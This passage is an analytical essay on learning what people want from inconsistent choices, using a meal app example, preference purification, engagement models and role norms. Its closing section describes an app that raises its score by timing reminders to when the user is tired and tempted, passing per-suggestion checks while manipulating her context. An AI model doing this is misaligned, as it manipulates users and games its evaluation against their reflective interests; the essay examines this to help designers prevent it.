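One proposal is to discard choices made by someone who misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, when the traffic is coming from the right, but nobody infers from this that they want to be hit. An analyst can identify such choices using evidence from psychology or neuroscience, or the person's own report of having overlooked something. The analyst then infers the person's ranking of the options from the remaining choices.

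Ignoring choices based on a misunderstanding would help with some of Ruth's dinners. The app could ignore her evening order for cake if the menu described it wrongly, or her morning choice of salad if she had forgotten that she would miss lunch. But on an ordinary day she knows what both dishes are and roughly how she will feel. To ignore the evening choice, the app's designers would have to count tiredness or craving as a failure to understand the options.

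Bernheim and Rangel do something similar for addiction. They cite evidence that repeated drug use damages the brain's system for predicting rewards, so that it malfunctions around cues such as the sight of the drug. They would therefore rely on choices the person makes away from those cues. A tired woman looking at cake might have a mild form of this malfunction, or she might simply want the cake. To tell which, we would need to know how much she ought to want it, which is the question the app started with.

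The two economists describe this disagreement themselves. Some people would trust the earlier choice because distance protects it from lapses of self-control. Others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it from a distance. The economists conclude that choices alone can't settle the disagreement. Their rule was appealing because it needed no theory of what is good for someone, and a list of errors that covered Ruth's cake would require one. Still, an explicit list is better than a judgment hidden in an average, because anyone who disagrees can put the discarded choices back and see which rankings disappear.

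Asking Ruth which choice should count doesn't fully solve the problem either, because she has to answer at a particular time. An answer she gives in the morning is one more choice made at a distance. The app could ask which of her answers should count, but that answer would have the same problem, and so would any later one.

### A rational person inside the ordinary one

Many behavioural economists go further and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen if they had made no mistakes. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. The best-known version comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges. A nudge steers people by changing how options appear, without removing any. Thaler and Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.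 An app that followed this approach would estimate what Ruth would order under those conditions and suggest it.

Energy companies sell identical power under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Calling that a mistake is uncontroversial because prices rank the tariffs regardless of how the customer feels, whereas there is no such ranking for salad and cake.

Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever dish is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. Purification works only if SuperReasoner's choice between cake and fruit wouldn't depend on which was at the front.

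Infante and colleagues see no reason to assume that. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do, but he can't work out from this how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth. If he can't rank the two, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever he feels like, which may be the one at the front. Self-control would help him only if he had already concluded that the fruit was better. They argue that purification assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how that agent arrives at its preferences.

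*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It appeals instead to structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, not the reasoning that produced them. This answers the charge that purification relies on bad psychology. But Ruth could make her attitudes fit together by giving up either the morning choice or the evening one, so the app can't use coherence alone to decide which dinner to suggest.

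The dispute arises from three claims that can't all be true: Ruth's choices change with the context, her choices show what is good for her, and what is good for her doesn't change with the context. Anyone who accepts the first has to give up one of the others. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* sorts the field's approaches by which of the last two they rely on. Purifiers hold that what is good for Ruth stays the same across contexts, and they give up the idea that every choice she makes reveals it.

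Sugden's alternative is to stop looking for the best option on people's behalf. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which asks what arrangements each person could agree to. Sugden's answer emphasises opportunity, because he thinks people have reason to want the chance to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent.

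On this view, the app should make both the salad and the cake easy to order in the evening. That is a good reason not to remove dishes, but it does little to help the app decide what to recommend, because it has to list something first and people like Joe take whatever comes first. Opportunity also becomes hard to measure if Ruth asks in the morning for the app to hide the cake that evening, because agreeing would let her commit herself but stop her from changing her mind.

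### What impulse does to engagement data

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why even a company that only wants to please its users can misjudge what they want when it learns from their clicks and viewing. They compare the company to the host of a party where a guest absent-mindedly eats nearly all the crisps. The host might conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, when she was hoping someone would take it away.

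In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each video there is a probability *p* that it has gripped the impulsive side, in which case she watches the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. It still wants more with probability *q* after each video, and once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it. While it is interested, a video is worth *v* on average, and the time would be worth *W* if she spent it elsewhere. If she visits at all, the expected number of videos and their net value to her reflective side are

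$$\text{videos} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first part of each formula covers the videos she wants to watch, and the second covers the ones she watches because she can't stop. She knows her own habits and stays away if the net value would be negative. With *v* at 2, *W* at 1 and *q* at 0.8, she wants five videos on average.

| Chance that a video grips her | Videos per visit | Net value to her |
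|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 75% | 8 | 2 |
| 83% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A service can make its videos so gripping that a user watches twice as much but their net value to her falls to zero. If the videos become slightly more gripping, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a service varies only how gripping its content is, the level that maximises viewing always leaves the user with no net value.

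Suppose the service had instead made videos that held her reflective interest for longer, with *q* at 0.9 and *p* at 0. She would again watch ten per visit, but they would be worth 10 to her. Her visits are equally long in both cases, so more data on their length won't distinguish the two.

Knowing the context won't help either if the model still learns only from behaviour, because knowing when Ruth is tired only helps it predict more accurately what will tempt her then. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that where people act often and quickly, records of their behaviour contain a disproportionate share of fast, emotional reactions. A meal app would therefore learn mostly from what people choose in the evening.

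Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value when no content is very gripping and all of it is about equally valuable. A service can test whether its own engagement data is misleading. Surveys produce too little data to train on, but they can show whether people are less satisfied after longer visits. If users tend to leave straight after a suggested break, the content was probably keeping them there against their wishes. A change that lengthens visits while making them rarer is another warning sign.

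Offering one option for each context worked for Ruth's film nights, but it seems worse when her choices conflict. When the researchers extended their model to menus, they found that a longer list gives the user a better chance of finding what she wants, but also a greater chance of seeing something her impulsive side can't resist. If Ruth sees a list with both salad and cake at night, her nighttime preferences decide which one she picks.

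Users can try to retrain an algorithm, but doing so takes sustained effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who opens a music service at work to hear calm music. The service chooses what to play next and benefits from longer listening. Suppose she listens to ten tracks on average when she accepts lively music and four when she accepts calm music. If she always accepts calm music, it becomes the better choice for the service only when she accepts lively music less than 40 per cent of the time. She has to refuse lively music consistently for some time before the algorithm learns that she came for calm music.

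*Compass* (2026) tries to make this work easier. It asks people about their reflective preferences while they browse a video feed, suggests new ones based on their behaviour, and keeps adjusting the feed to match. Users can also set how often it interrupts them. The prompts are convenient, but people answer them while scrolling, when they may not be at their most reflective.

All these proposals side with the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that its preferences are the person's actual ones; their model doesn't show this. Infante and colleagues question the idea behind this assumption, because slow, deliberate thinking may exist mainly to help when automatic responses run into trouble, and it need not have a full set of preferences of its own. The assumption is most convincing for someone who often regrets an evening of scrolling and rarely regrets stopping early. Regret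 is less decisive for Ruth's cake, because regretting it at breakfast would be another judgment she makes in the morning.

### Writing the context into the outcome

Ruth's choices may be consistent. If "cake when tired" is a different outcome from "cake when rested", she can prefer one to salad and not the other. Including the context in the outcome also showed that the guest who left the last biscuit was choosing consistently.

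Adding context to the description of the options without limit makes any behaviour consistent. If we label each option with everything about the moment of choice, including the date and time, we can give a utility of 1 to whatever Ruth picked on each occasion and 0 to everything she turned down. These utilities fit her record perfectly, but the same method would fit any other record just as well. They also can't predict what she will choose tomorrow, because tomorrow's cake has a new label. Bernheim and Rangel point out that if every feature of a decision goes into the description of the options, each option appears in only one decision, so no past choice can guide advice about a new one.

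In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if the difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. By this test, taking the last biscuit is different from taking one of several, because taking the last one is impolite. Choosing a cake from the front of the counter seems to be the same outcome as choosing it from elsewhere on the counter, because the cake is the same.

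Bernheim and Rangel suggest a more practical test, asking whether the feature would remain if someone else made the choice. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour belongs in the description. They also count hunger while eating as part of the outcome. The moment when Ruth chooses does not belong in the description, because it disappears when the app chooses for her.

Both tests give the same answer about her dinner. Ruth will be tired when she eats, whether she orders in the morning or the evening, so both choices are between "salad when tired" and "cake when tired". Including her tiredness in the outcome therefore doesn't remove the conflict. To remove it, we would need an outcome like "cake chosen when tired", which describes the choice rather than the dinner.

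The answer changes if Ruth did not expect to be tired. Her morning choice was then about a different dinner from the one she got, so the app has a good reason to follow her evening choice. Describing the choices carefully therefore resolves some conflicts, including all those between Ruth's film choices, because an evening with friends is different from one without them.

Someone applying Broome's limit must still judge which differences are worth caring about, and people will disagree. Infante and colleagues cite the theorist Michael Bacharach, who held that nothing in decision theory determines which options count as the same. If Joe sees "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as different options, his choices are consistent as he sees them. We need a reason from outside the theory to say he is wrong.

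### Preferences about which preference should rule

That reason might come from the person. In the post *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong describes someone who prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or who wants oranges only after several days of apples. Someone might also want apples today and wrongly believe she will want them tomorrow. Armstrong takes this as a reason to study people's preferences over time instead of asking them once.

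He also points out that people can have preferences about their preferences, such as "I want to be able to follow my different tastes at different times". Ruth would probably say that about films. She might say about dinner, "Hold me to what I ordered in the morning," or "Let me have the cake, I've earned it." Either answer would be more useful to the app than another hundred orders.

These higher-level preferences can change with the context too. Ruth may want the app to be strict in the morning and to leave her alone in the evening. Bernheim and Rangel would also object that giving such an instruction priority over ordinary choices is a judgment that choices can't justify. That is a fair objection to a theory of welfare based only on choice, but a service doesn't need such a theory before it takes instructions. A rule that Ruth endorses both in the morning and in the evening is a much better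 guide than an average of her orders, so the app should ask her at both times, not just when she signs up.

### Norms for a role

If Ruth's instructions also conflict, the app's role might determine which one it should follow. Suppose a customer orders a salad and then asks for cake instead. A waiter would bring the cake without comment, but a diet coach she had hired would remind her of her plan. They treat her earlier choice differently because they have different jobs, not because either has worked out what she truly prefers.

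Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people they affect, instead of trying to satisfy a person's preferences as such. They say it is unclear what matching preferences would mean when those preferences change or conflict across contexts. Setting standards may be simple for a narrow tool, but a general-purpose assistant can act as a waiter and then as a coach an hour later. For such systems they propose the ideal of a good assistant. That is a sensible aim, but people who agree on it may still disagree about how the assistant should handle a conflict like the one over the cake.

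Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues propose a related view, the appropriateness framework, in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They describe AI failures as behaviour that doesn't suit the context, where others describe departures from a single set of human values. Blunt criticism can count as honesty in one group and rudeness in another, so an assistant trained on one group's norms will offend the other. They do not expect people to agree on the right norms, even with more information and time to think. Societies manage such disagreements with courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise, and people can accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair.

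This helps most in situations that already have norms. The tests of remembered preferences suggested that a letter to a bank has well-known conventions, unlike a shared bowl of noodles. Ruth's dinner has even fewer conventions, since nobody else is eating it.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, proposed collecting guidance separately for each context. A chatbot interviews people about what they think matters in a particular situation and turns their answers into short descriptions of values. Participants then judge whether one value is a wiser guide than another in that situation, and the researchers combine these judgments into a graph. They tested this on 500 Americans with three deliberately divisive questions, including one about abortion. About 89 per cent felt the process represented them well, and about as many thought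 the result was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

That is encouraging, because people who disagree about abortion rarely agree that a procedure was fair. But the participants were judging the process and its result, so we can't tell from their approval whether a model that followed the graph would give better advice. The method also ranks values by what other people consider wise. An app could adapt it to Ruth by asking what matters to her about dinner after a long day. "I want to look forward to something" and "I want to sleep well" are more useful answers than "cake" and "salad", because a warm, filling dinner might satisfy both wishes.

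If an approach relies on norms, someone has to set them. A meal company writing the standards for its own app may define good service in a way that sells more cake, while doctors may write standards that push health advice on people who only wanted dinner. Leibo and colleagues warn that imposing a single standard can become coercive, because it treats people who don't fit it as irrational. Negotiation reduces this risk, but the people with the most influence may still get the norms they prefer.

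Paternalism is less of a worry when Ruth picks the role herself. A coach she hired acts on her authority when it mentions the salad, and she can dismiss it. An app that hides the cake without telling her, because its designers think evening choices don't count, has taken the decision away from her. Bernheim and Rangel allow others to substitute their judgment when nearly all of someone's choices are unreliable, as with young children or people with dementia, which is far from true of a tired adult.

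### Systems that can choose the context

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that scoring a system by what a person prefers in the current context may reward it for manipulating that context. They think such scores may still be good enough for systems with limited reach.

Suppose the meal app earns a score equal to how much Ruth wants the dish at the moment she orders it. At five o'clock the dish she wants most is a salad, worth 7 to her then. At ten at night it is cake, worth 9. An app that can't affect when she orders should suggest salad at five and cake at ten. One that controls the timing of its reminders will send them at ten. In symbols, it has moved from the first of these problems to the second:

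$$\max_a u(a,c) \qquad \longrightarrow \qquad \max_{c,\,a} u(a,c)$$

The app never suggests a dish she doesn't want at that moment, so it would pass a test that checked each suggestion against its context. A better model of her contexts would make the problem worse, because the app could time the reminder more precisely. Autoplay can work the same way. A service removes the pause in which a viewer might decide to stop, and so creates the state of mind it then caters to.

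Designers can reduce this incentive by fixing the context before the system acts. They could score the app on the dinner Ruth would have wanted at her usual ordering time, so it gains nothing by waiting until she is tired. That baseline may be hard to define after the app has shaped her habits for a year. They could also let only Ruth switch modes, as some chatbots let their users do. That works as long as the app can't pressure her with repeated prompts to switch.

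People can change a context without manipulating anyone. A friend who suggests a walk before dinner, for example, changes what Ruth will want to eat. One way to tell such a change from manipulation is to ask Ruth about it before and after it happens. She might be glad of the walk at both times. But if she objects in the morning to the app's reminders at ten, and still objects after getting one, the app should stop sending them. Bernheim and Rangel's rule can settle this case because her choices agree, though it could not settle whether she should have the salad or the cake.
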